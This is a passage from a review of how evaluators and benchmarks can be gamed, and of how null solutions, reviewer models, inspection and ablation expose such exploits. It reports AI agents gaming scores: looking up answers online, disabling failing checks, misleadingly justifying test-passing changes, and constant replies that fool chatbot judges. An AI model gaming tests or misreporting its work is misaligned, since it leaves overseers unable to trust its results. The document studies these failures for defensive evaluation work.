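These results don't prove that a model with a higher score ignored the premise. To find out how much the clues helped, Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models on the questions their classifier got wrong. The models' accuracy was roughly 15 points lower than on the full SNLI test set. These questions may also have been harder or more ambiguous, which could explain some of the drop.

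The order of the data can also reveal the answer. Shao and colleagues studied a task in which a program must work out which variables cause which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A program that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut.

A useful trivial baseline for programs that invent molecules is one that barely changes its training data. Renz and colleagues built one called AddCarbon, which takes a known molecule, inserts a carbon atom at a random place and keeps the result if it is chemically valid and not in the training data. AddCarbon had perfect or nearly perfect scores for validity, uniqueness and novelty on a standard benchmark. It scored 0.87 on a measure of how closely its molecules resembled real ones, higher than all but one of the trained generators in the comparison. Adding one atom was enough for novelty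 because the benchmark counted any molecule that differed from every training molecule as novel.

### Known correct answers and known rankings

Null solutions test whether an evaluator accepts bad work. Researchers can also submit answers they know to be correct to check whether it rejects good work.

Zhu and colleagues describe a database task that asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one correct query returns all of them and another returns only one. The evaluator compares a query's results with those of a single reference query, so it can reject a reasonable answer.

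An evaluator can also stop working after its release. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found enough mistaken rejections to affect how people should read the scores. Because the sample included only attempts marked as failures, it can't show how often those benchmarks accept bad work.

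Researchers can also submit two solutions whose correct ranking they know. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested evaluators that give partial credit for unfinished tasks, using 15 pairs of runs that ended with the same parts of the task complete. In many pairs, one agent had completed extra steps and then undone them. An evaluator that gave credit for the most progress reached at any point scored the second run of each pair 0.252 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

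Yang and colleagues then took 14 runs and undid some of the finished work in each. The same evaluator did not lower its score for any of them. One language-model judge detected the loss in 10 of the runs, and another detected it in 12. An evaluator that checked only the final state caught all 14, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had defined progress by the final state.

### A short procedure

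Researchers can run these tests before a search begins:

1. Write down what each trivial submission should score. The expected score is not always zero. In the EGFR data described earlier, so few molecules are active that a model that calls every molecule inactive is right 95% of the time. Nothing is wrong with the labels, but 95% accuracy on this data is no achievement.
2. Submit an empty answer, an answer of the wrong length, a constant, a random answer and the unchanged input. For an agent benchmark, include an agent that stops at once and one that replies with everything it can find.
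3. Hide the part of the input that should matter most and see how well a simple program does without it.
4. Submit several correct answers that differ in form, a simple solution that should fall short, and copies of a correct answer with deliberate mistakes.
5. Compare the scores with the predictions. If a bad submission outscores a good one, find out why and repair the evaluator. Then repeat all the tests, because a repair can cause new errors.

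*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that control events in games, requires similar tests before accepting a task. In every scenario, the proper solution must pass and a naive one must fail. Task writers also run a random program and a set of deliberately faulty solutions, and record which faults the evaluator misses.

A trivial solution can pass if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes every test. Submitting that program to the evaluator would expose the problem.

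Once a surprising result has appeared, researchers can base another null solution on its oddest feature. For example, after the two-sample output won the signal task, they could have submitted two arbitrary numbers. A high score would have shown that the program's method contributed little to its success.

Few benchmark developers publish such tests. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, six had a reference solution that could serve as the known correct answer. Only GAIA reported a score for anything like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

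### Why passing is weak evidence

A null solution can reveal only the flaws that somebody thought to test. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, using "null models" that gave the same reply to every question on three benchmarks where GPT-4 judges chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a chatbot's replies to 805 questions with those of a reference model, they first tried simple constants such as "Pick me!" and self-praising replies. These won less than 1% of the comparisons. Anyone who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the benchmark was safe from constant replies.

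They then wrote a constant reply that confused the judge about which answers it was comparing. An automated search improved the reply, using questions from a different dataset rather than from the benchmarks. The next table compares both versions with the best verified chatbot on each benchmark at the time.

| Benchmark | Crafted constant | After automated search | Best verified chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
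| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

All of these replies were useless to the person asking. The crafted constants differed from the simple ones only in how much effort went into fooling the judge, and an optimizer can put in far more effort than a researcher who tries a few null solutions.

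Passive submissions cannot expose some flaws in an evaluator. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' signal task, one program scored 200 million by replacing the function that calculated the correlation. An empty or constant output would have left that function alone, so it would not have revealed that a program could replace it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that an agent's score also depends on the tools that the benchmark provides. An agent that does nothing cannot reveal faults in those tools because it never uses them.

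In a made-up example, 70 of 100 evaluators have a serious flaw, and simple null solutions expose 21 of those 70. The other 79 evaluators pass, but 49 of them are flawed, so passing lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 70% to 62%. Failing is much stronger evidence, because a null solution that beats the correct answer proves that the evaluator ranks some solutions wrongly.

### Deliberate attacks and repairs

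A more demanding test is to search for exploits on purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) had a coding agent look for ways to score highly on ten agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. The agent got nearly perfect scores on nine and reported 219 separate flaws. One of WebArena's main weaknesses was its loose text matching, which Zhu and colleagues had reported ten months earlier.

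Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when the first agent searched again, it often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that remained vulnerable tended to have a basic design problem, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. On WebArena and OSWorld, which had sounder designs, the first agent could no longer find a working exploit after three rounds of repairs, though a different attacker might still find one.

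Researchers have also improved some of the other evaluators. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the signal and table tasks for their own experiments, but earlier papers still contain scores from the original evaluators.

Zheng and colleagues had less success protecting the chatbot benchmarks. They tried keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and publishing only reworded versions. With a smaller model as the judge, a constant reply tuned on the reworded versions still had a 92% win rate under the secret instructions. A filter for unusual text also failed to catch their first crafted reply, although a person reading it would have seen at once that it answered none of the questions.

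## Watching the behavior and reading the code

A person who looks directly at a result can sometimes recognize an exploit that no automatic test was designed to catch. To work out how a candidate got its score, researchers can replay its behavior, read its program, go through its action log or show it to an expert.

### Jumping creatures and underground maps

When Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, he first scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but it also occasionally produced a tall, motionless tower whose center of gravity was high from the start. To rule out towers, Krcah switched to the measure described earlier, based on the block that started lowest. Some extremely tall creatures then improved their scores nearly tenfold.

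He found out why by watching them. Their bodies were a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. Turning a pole upside down raises its foot by roughly the pole's length, which also explains the size of the scores. A taller creature therefore scores more without jumping. An explanation like this is better evidence than a feeling that something looks wrong, because researchers can test it, for example by lengthening the pole.

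Sometimes a glance at a design's dimensions is enough to reveal an exploit. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier optimizer. The system met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

Other results look wrong only to a specialist. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The algorithm rated each layout by a standard geological score based on how the waves align. It found layouts with very high scores, and the researchers were delighted until they showed them to an expert. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could consider them a solution.

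The expert knew what real rock formations look like, and the score didn't include that knowledge. Judging by resemblance works well here because the search was supposed to describe something that already exists. It works less well for a new design or strategy, which doesn't have to resemble the old ones. Go players were so shocked by AlphaGo's Move 37 that they thought the operator might have made a mistake, according to an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote.

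### The symmetry in FunSearch's programs

Inspection can also support the claim that a result is a genuine discovery. FunSearch returns a program that builds a set of points, rather than just a list of the points, so mathematicians can read the program to see how the set is constructed.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that built an admissible set, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets in higher dimensions. Each point in the set had 12 coordinates. The researchers noticed that the coordinates fell into four groups of three and that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged, a symmetry that nobody had specified in advance.

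The symmetry makes the search much smaller. With three possible values per coordinate, there are 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 points. The rotations group them into 11<sup>4</sup> = 14,641 families, and a symmetric set must include all of a family or none of it. Searching only symmetric sets made larger problems manageable and led to the improved lower bound described earlier.

The evaluator could check the new sets exactly, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone understood the code correctly. But reading the code gave the researchers an idea that worked on problems the original program had not solved. A program that had only exploited a bug would be unlikely to lead them to such an idea.

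### A second language model as reviewer

Most searches produce far more code than anyone can read. A single AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve mostly looked at the score chart, the constructions and pictures of them. Some let a promising experiment run longer to see whether a simpler version of the solution would appear.

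A language model had checked the researchers' setups for known loopholes, but it couldn't inspect programs that didn't exist yet. One mathematician said of the optimizer that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks programs for exploits during the search. One coding agent writes a program, and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents for new programs, which keeps their exploits from spreading.

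The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best valid sums were about 2.636. Without the reviewer, some programs written by the model GPT-5.2-Codex scored more than 10 billion. Geometry rules this out, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, and the sum of *n* radii therefore cannot exceed

√(*n*/*π*),

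which is about 2.88 for 26 circles. For the searches without a reviewer, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining score was 2.63599. The best search with a reviewer reached the same figure. The reviewer therefore had no clear advantage over a simple score cap here, but it could matter more on a problem with no known limit.

The reviewer flagged an average of 26 out of 338 programs in one setup and 92 out of 568 in another, but none of the programs written by a smaller model. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure the reviewer's accuracy, so some of the flagged programs may have been legitimate.

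### How many exploits reviewers catch

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know whether there is an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such cases by changing software tests to contradict the written instructions. A program can then pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass is an exploit.

Language models caught most of these exploits in short programming problems but far fewer in tasks involving several files. In one task, an agent had to stop the web framework Django from using an outdated setting name, but the altered test required it. The agent gave the old name priority and justified this as "backward compatibility." The reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation, although the change did the opposite of what the agent was supposed to do.

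In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) relied on people to determine which solutions were exploits. They gave coding agents difficult problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit, then had language models review the solutions. People checked the solutions that any automatic method had flagged, but only a sample of the others, so an exploit that every automatic method missed would probably not appear in the results.

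Exploits and honest mistakes can inflate a score by the same amount, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied whether reviewers can tell them apart. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without doing the work. A program replayed each run to identify these actions, then undid them to see whether they had raised the score.

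| Reviewer and material | Exploits caught | Other work wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models, *ImpossibleBench*, short problems | 86–89% | Not established |
| Claude Sonnet 4, *ImpossibleBench*, multi-file tasks | 42–50% | Not established |
| Claude Opus 4, *ImpossibleBench*, multi-file tasks | 57–65% | Not established |
| GPT-5, Gabor and colleagues | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kezendirane | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 honest failures |
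| Llama 3.1 8B, Kezendirane, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 honest failures |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Kezendirane, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 honest failures |

Changing the prompt for Llama, a small model, mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini did better on the same runs, though 14 exploits are too few for a precise estimate. If its error rates held elsewhere, a flag from Gemini would multiply the odds of an exploit by about 22, while a clean review would multiply the odds that the work was honest by only 2.7. If half of all suspicious results were exploits, 27% of those that passed review would be exploits. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so current reviewers may do better.

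Kezendirane also wrote a simple program with one rule for each of the two known exploits. It caught all 14 and wrongly flagged one honest failure, beating every language model. But it could not catch an exploit it had no rule for.

To test a new kind of exploit, Kezendirane scripted runs in which the agent padded its list of orders. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds two orders from another batch and finishes those, its score rises to 67% (four of six), with no further progress on the original task. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. In one version of the test, Gemini mentioned the extra orders in all 25 explanations but never concluded that they had inflated the score.

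Llama flagged all 25 padded runs and, in one version of the test, none of 25 honest failures. Yet every explanation it gave in that version falsely described the agent as having removed required orders. When it received more evidence about each action, it also flagged 15 of the honest failures. It might be useful as an alarm, but anyone who relied on its explanations would look for the wrong exploit.

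Reviewers do better when they can compare several pieces of work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial logs of coding sessions, 268 of which contained exploits. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when given one log at a time and 63% when given a group. Macro F1 reflects both misses and false alarms, and a reviewer that never flagged anything would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single logs but missed most of the exploits. Models also tended to clear an exploit if the user in the log had accepted the work.

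Researchers know much less about how accurate people are, because studies usually treat human verdicts as the right answers. Three software engineers checked the logs for Deshpande and colleagues. Their agreement on whether a log contained an exploit was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half of the logs contained exploits, that score would mean agreement on about 89% of the logs.

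### The US government's review of agent logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used language models to search the logs of its past evaluations for exploits. In December 2025, it published the ones that people had confirmed.

Some agents looked up the answers. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, an agent must find a secret piece of text. Across 40 challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got the text from a solution posted online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

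Other agents satisfied the scoring code without doing the task. On 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without writing a general fix. In one, it disabled a software check that was failing. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular security flaw to make a server stop responding, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead.

CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much. Some flagged every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then sorted the flagged cases and used them to write more precise instructions. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models and told them each task's intended solution, which greatly reduced false alarms. CAISI warned that the system could still have missed cases.

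Researchers working on an open problem have no intended solution for a reviewer to compare results against. Flagging every unexpected method would also flag every genuine discovery, so a person has to examine the flagged methods before anyone rejects them.

### Results that only look right

An optimizer scored by an inspector can learn to satisfy the inspector without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained on people's judgments to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera at a different angle would also have exposed the trick.

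A reviewer inside a search, as in Vesper, faces a similar problem. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits and a search produces 26. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one exploit gets through. That exploit could have an enormous score and become the parent of many later programs. Someone who played no part in the search, and ideally isn't hoping for a breakthrough, should therefore inspect the final winner.

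Long logs make inspection harder. Kezendirane cites work by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when those actions came after a very long stretch of harmless activity. Examining a log in shorter pieces can help, but a reviewer may then miss an exploit spread across several pieces.

A language model may also judge its own work too favorably. *BAITBENCH* (2026) runs this risk because GPT-5.4 is both one of the agents and one of the two judges of whether the agents' improvements are genuine. Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, though both models may still overlook the same problems.

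Researchers can rely less on a reviewer's opinion by asking for a claim they can test. For example, if a reviewer says that extra orders inflated an agent's score, the researchers can remove those orders and recalculate it.

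## Removing parts to find what a solution relies on

A claim about how a candidate works is often easiest to test by taking something away. In an ablation, which biologists would call a lesion or a knockout, researchers disable one part of a solution, or one of its inputs, and score it again. If *v* stands for the score, the loss from removing part *i* is

*v*(everything) − *v*(everything except *i*).

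Before removing anything, researchers should write down what a genuine solution would have to use and what it shouldn't need. They score the intact solution several times to see how much its score varies by chance. Then they disable one part at a time, rescoring the solution and restoring the part before moving on. They should be suspicious if the score stays about the same without information that the task requires, or if it drops sharply without something irrelevant, such as a caption in the corner of a photograph.

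The way researchers disable an input also affects the result. Setting it to zero may give the solution a value it has never received before, so it could fail even if it doesn't rely on the information in that input. Shuffling the input's values between trials keeps them realistic but makes them uninformative. A partial-input baseline, which trains a new program without the input, can show that a shortcut exists, but only an ablation shows whether a particular solution depends on that input.

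### The food-choosing networks and the step counter

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tested whether neural networks made of separate modules forget less when they learn something new. In their food-choosing task, described earlier, some networks exploited the alternating order of food and poison instead of learning which objects were safe. Every generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were safe, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

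Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons. Cutting the input that identified the object would not have changed such a network's score, but it would have greatly lowered the score of a network that had learned about the objects. Evolution had in effect already done this ablation, since the networks scored well without connections that a genuine solution needs.

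In a different experiment, taking a program apart confirmed that it had an ability the researchers had not expected. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, evolved self-copying programs that collected food along a winding trail. Programs earned a bonus for staying on the trail and lost some of it for stepping off. They could sense only the cell they stood on, so the researchers thought that even the best program would have to step past the end of the trail to find it. In one of 50 populations, a program completed the right-turning trails without ever stepping off them.

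The researchers traced this to a loop of 16 instructions that counted the program's steps. After 127 steps, the loop ended and the program turned back along the trail. They then replaced the instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. Twelve of the 16 were necessary on right-turning trails and eight on left-turning trails, where the same loop counted rotations instead of steps.

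One result looked wrong because the instruction that added one to the counter seemed necessary only on left-turning trails, although the program counted its steps only on right-turning ones. A program could collect its bonus only if it finished copying itself. Without the instruction, the program got stuck in an endless loop on left-turning trails and never finished copying itself. On right-turning trails it soon wandered off and stopped, but it still copied itself, with a much smaller bonus. A pass-or-fail measure had hidden most of the damage, which is a good reason to record the size of each loss.

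The program did have a counter, but it was less general than in the account by Lehman and colleagues, where the program simply stops at the trail's end. Both right-turning trails used during evolution happened to have 127 steps after the third turn. The program took its count from the position of one of its own instructions, and it first succeeded on these trails when a mutation inserted an extra instruction that pushed this one to position 128. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a trail, the program turned back before reaching the end. On an unfamiliar, longer trail, it never left the loop and failed to copy itself.

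The program and the food-choosing networks both relied on an accidental pattern in their training. The networks used the pattern to avoid learning about the objects, which was the ability under study. The trail experiment, however, was about the evolution of memory, and the program had to remember its past steps to use the pattern. The program therefore counts as a discovery about what evolution can build, though not as a reliable way to find the end of a trail.

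### Thompson's tone detector

The best-known ablation of an evolved design, reported in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had a much stranger result. Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock or outside timing components. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

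The experiment tested every candidate on the physical chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. For each candidate, a computer loaded 1,800 bits of settings onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and compared the average output voltage for each tone. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit switched between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

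To see which cells mattered, Thompson then traced the wiring and found that only about half of the circuit had a connected path to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random, one at a time. It fixed each cell's output at a constant value, rescored the circuit, and released the cell if the score fell. By the end, all but 32 cells were fixed.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. Fixing most of these cells had small effects, such as stray pulses or a short delay. But fixing one disrupted the circuit severely, even though no other cell took the fixed value as an input.

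These cells must have affected their neighbors by some route other than the normal wiring. Lehman and colleagues attribute the effect to electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson suggested this only as a possibility, along with interaction through the power supply. Later analysis showed that the cells lay on or beside wires where the exact signal delay was critical. Changing those delays in a simulation had an effect similar to that of interfering with the cells.

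Researchers could not fully explain how the circuit measured time. It showed no activity while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, it responded correctly to how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this.

The search for unnecessary cells also made mistakes. Fixing certain cells in one corner one at a time reduced the score by too little for the program to detect, but the loss was obvious once all of them were fixed. If noise hides any loss below 1%, for example, ten removals that each lower the score by 0.9% can together lower it by 9% without any single loss being detected. Thompson dealt with this by watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes to catch rare errors.

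### The dispute over calling it an exploit

The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution the chip's temperature was between about 26°C and 36°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped out. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, errors appeared for the lower tone. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model.

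Newer chips show the same problem. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on four chips at frequencies within about 6% of one another.

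An engineer who wants a design to manufacture can reasonably call Thompson's circuit an exploit, because it took advantage of being tested on only one chip and in one temperature range. Thompson described this overly close fit as the outstanding problem with his approach, and proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

But the circuit did distinguish the tones, unlike a later evolved "oscillator" that merely picked up radio signals from nearby equipment. Lehman and colleagues list the tone circuit among unexpected but valid solutions. Whitley and colleagues go further and argue that designers waste a resource when they ignore a chip's imperfections.

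The dependence was also less rigid than the story suggests. In the new part of the chip, another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that the experiment also produced a tone detector on a modern chip. The approach therefore doesn't need one particular piece of silicon, even if each finished circuit does. Both sides accept that the circuit relies on the odd cells but disagree about whether a good design may rely on them, so further ablation would not settle the dispute.

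### Interchangeable parts and the Shapley value

Removing one part at a time can badly mislead researchers when parts can substitute for each other. Suppose that a program gains 100 points by storing results instead of recalculating them, and that it keeps them in two places, either of which is enough. Removing one store leaves the score unchanged because the other remains. A researcher who tests each store separately would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the score by 100 points.

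Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2004, which Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) explain in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Researchers imagine starting with every part disabled and restoring the parts one by one. Each part gets credit for the rise in the score when it returns, averaged over every possible order:

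*γ*<sub>i</sub> = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of parts, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *S* is the set of parts restored before *i* in each order. The score with every part disabled is set to zero.

Two stores can be put back in only two orders. If A returns first, it raises the score by 100 and B adds nothing. If B returns first, the reverse is true. Each store therefore has a Shapley value of (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and the two values add up to the full 100 points.

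The Shapley value alone can't show that the stores are interchangeable. If the program needed both to gain anything, whichever was added back second would get all the credit, and each would again average 50. To distinguish these cases, Kaufman and colleagues calculate an interaction, which is the value of the two parts together minus the value of each without the other.

| | Either store is enough | Both stores are needed |
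| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 100 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 100 |
| Loss from removing both | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 | 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 |

A negative interaction means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they depend on each other. A part's Shapley value can also be negative, if the system does better on average without it. Kaufman and colleagues found a negative value for one pair of sensory neurons in a worm that steers toward certain chemicals.

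The main drawback is the number of experiments. A system with *n* parts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of working and disabled parts. For the 32 cells in Thompson's circuit, that is about 4.3 billion, which would take 680 years at five seconds each. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 orders for each part and got almost identical results with 10,000. For Thompson's circuit, 1,000 orders would take less than two days.

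Another option is to predict the missing results. Kaufman and colleagues had data on 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, and trained a model to estimate the other 11. This is riskier for a surprising design, because the model may fail to predict an unusual interaction.

### Source tags and AI-designed programs

Ablation can also expose shortcuts in trained image classifiers. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs. Maps of which pixels influenced its answers highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. The classifier no longer reported a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it did report one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. The test pictures came from the same collection,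 so the test score didn't reveal this reliance on the tag.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a program written by a language model. If the program contains five changes to a known algorithm, they can undo each change, and then combinations of changes, to see which ones produce the gain. They can also remove parts of the search. Without evolution, for example, the language model writes each program independently of the others.

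The transaction-scheduling comparison by Oved and colleagues, described earlier, was an ablation of this kind. The large apparent benefit of evolution almost disappeared once the researchers excluded programs that had left out transactions. An ablation relies on the same scores as the original result, so researchers need to fix the evaluator before they decide which part produced the improvement.

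### Dependence, legitimacy and damage

An ablation shows what a score depends on, but researchers still have to judge whether a genuine solution could depend on the same thing. Sims's twitching swimmers would have slowed down without the body parts they twitched, but a genuine swimmer would also slow down without its fins. The result is much easier to interpret when no genuine solution should use the part. For example, if a program is supposed to predict future workloads and its score collapses when it can no longer read a file containing them, it was almost certainly taking its predictions from that file.

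A solution may also fail after an ablation simply because it is damaged. The trail-following program got stuck in an endless loop on left-turning trails because the ablation had removed its means of exiting the loop. Its complete failure there could be mistaken for evidence that it had been counting its steps on those trails. Researchers can check for such damage by disabling an unrelated part of similar size, or by testing whether the solution's other abilities survive. They can also avoid the problem by leaving the solution intact and adding the suspected cue to a different input. The classifier that mistook a car for a horse was intact, so damage could not explain its answer.

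After removing a part, researchers sometimes let the optimizer adapt before they score the solution again. This shows whether a good solution can do without the part, but not whether the original solution used it. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen ran such a test by accident in 1996, while evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A bug disabled the arm's main motor, and Lehman and colleagues report that evolution then took five times as long. The new networks turned the whole robot by slowly swinging its elbow away from the target and whipping it back. They reached the target without the motor, but it would be wrong to conclude that the earlier networks had never needed it.

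## Game-playing agents: program bugs and new strategies

A game program both creates the world an agent plays in and scores its play. Human players also follow the game's written rules and the customs of other players, which sometimes conflict with the program. An agent that learns by trial and error encounters only the program.

In the board game Go, the way people customarily score a game can differ from a program's rules. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stranded stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go skip this step and count every stone still on the board. A player who stops before capturing some stranded enemy stones can therefore lose a game that most human opponents would have conceded.

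Other customs are so obvious that nobody writes them down. In one task in *CheatBench* (2026), a language-model agent has to win a chess or Go game against an opponent that the instructions describe as another model's agent. The task measures how well the agent itself plays, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go engine. Most tournament players would assume such help was cheating.

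### Two ways to score in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colors and avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks on this and seven other Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, scored each copy on one game and combined the best 50 into the next network.

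One of the resulting Q*bert players collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. The trick relied on the game's ordinary rules for points and lives and didn't require a programming error.

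Another player did find a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random. The game then made the platforms blink instead of moving on to the second level, and it awarded points so rapidly that the score was close to 1 million when time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game did this.

The same network played all 30 test games, but the trick failed in 22 of them. Each game began with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing, so the timing varied. The average score was 263,242, which is probably not close to the score of any single game. The algorithm's next-best training run averaged 16,673, so almost any check for unusually high scores would have flagged a score near 1 million.

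The failures themselves are poor evidence of a bug, because legitimate strategies can also be unreliable. In Breakout, the best network learned the well-known and legitimate strategy of making a hole at one side of the brick wall and sending the ball through it, but its scores averaged 106 with a standard deviation of 158. Randomly repeating actions, as in the Atari test described earlier, might have ruined both strategies.

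Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, told the BBC that the blinking "certainly doesn't look right." He doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way, according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug* adds that he couldn't say much about other versions. His opinion is good evidence that the designers never intended the behavior, but we can't tell from it whether the fault was in the Atari 2600 game or in the emulator, the software that imitated the console.

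### Box surfing, StarCraft and CoastRunners

Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At first the playground had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. Once the researchers enclosed the playground, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

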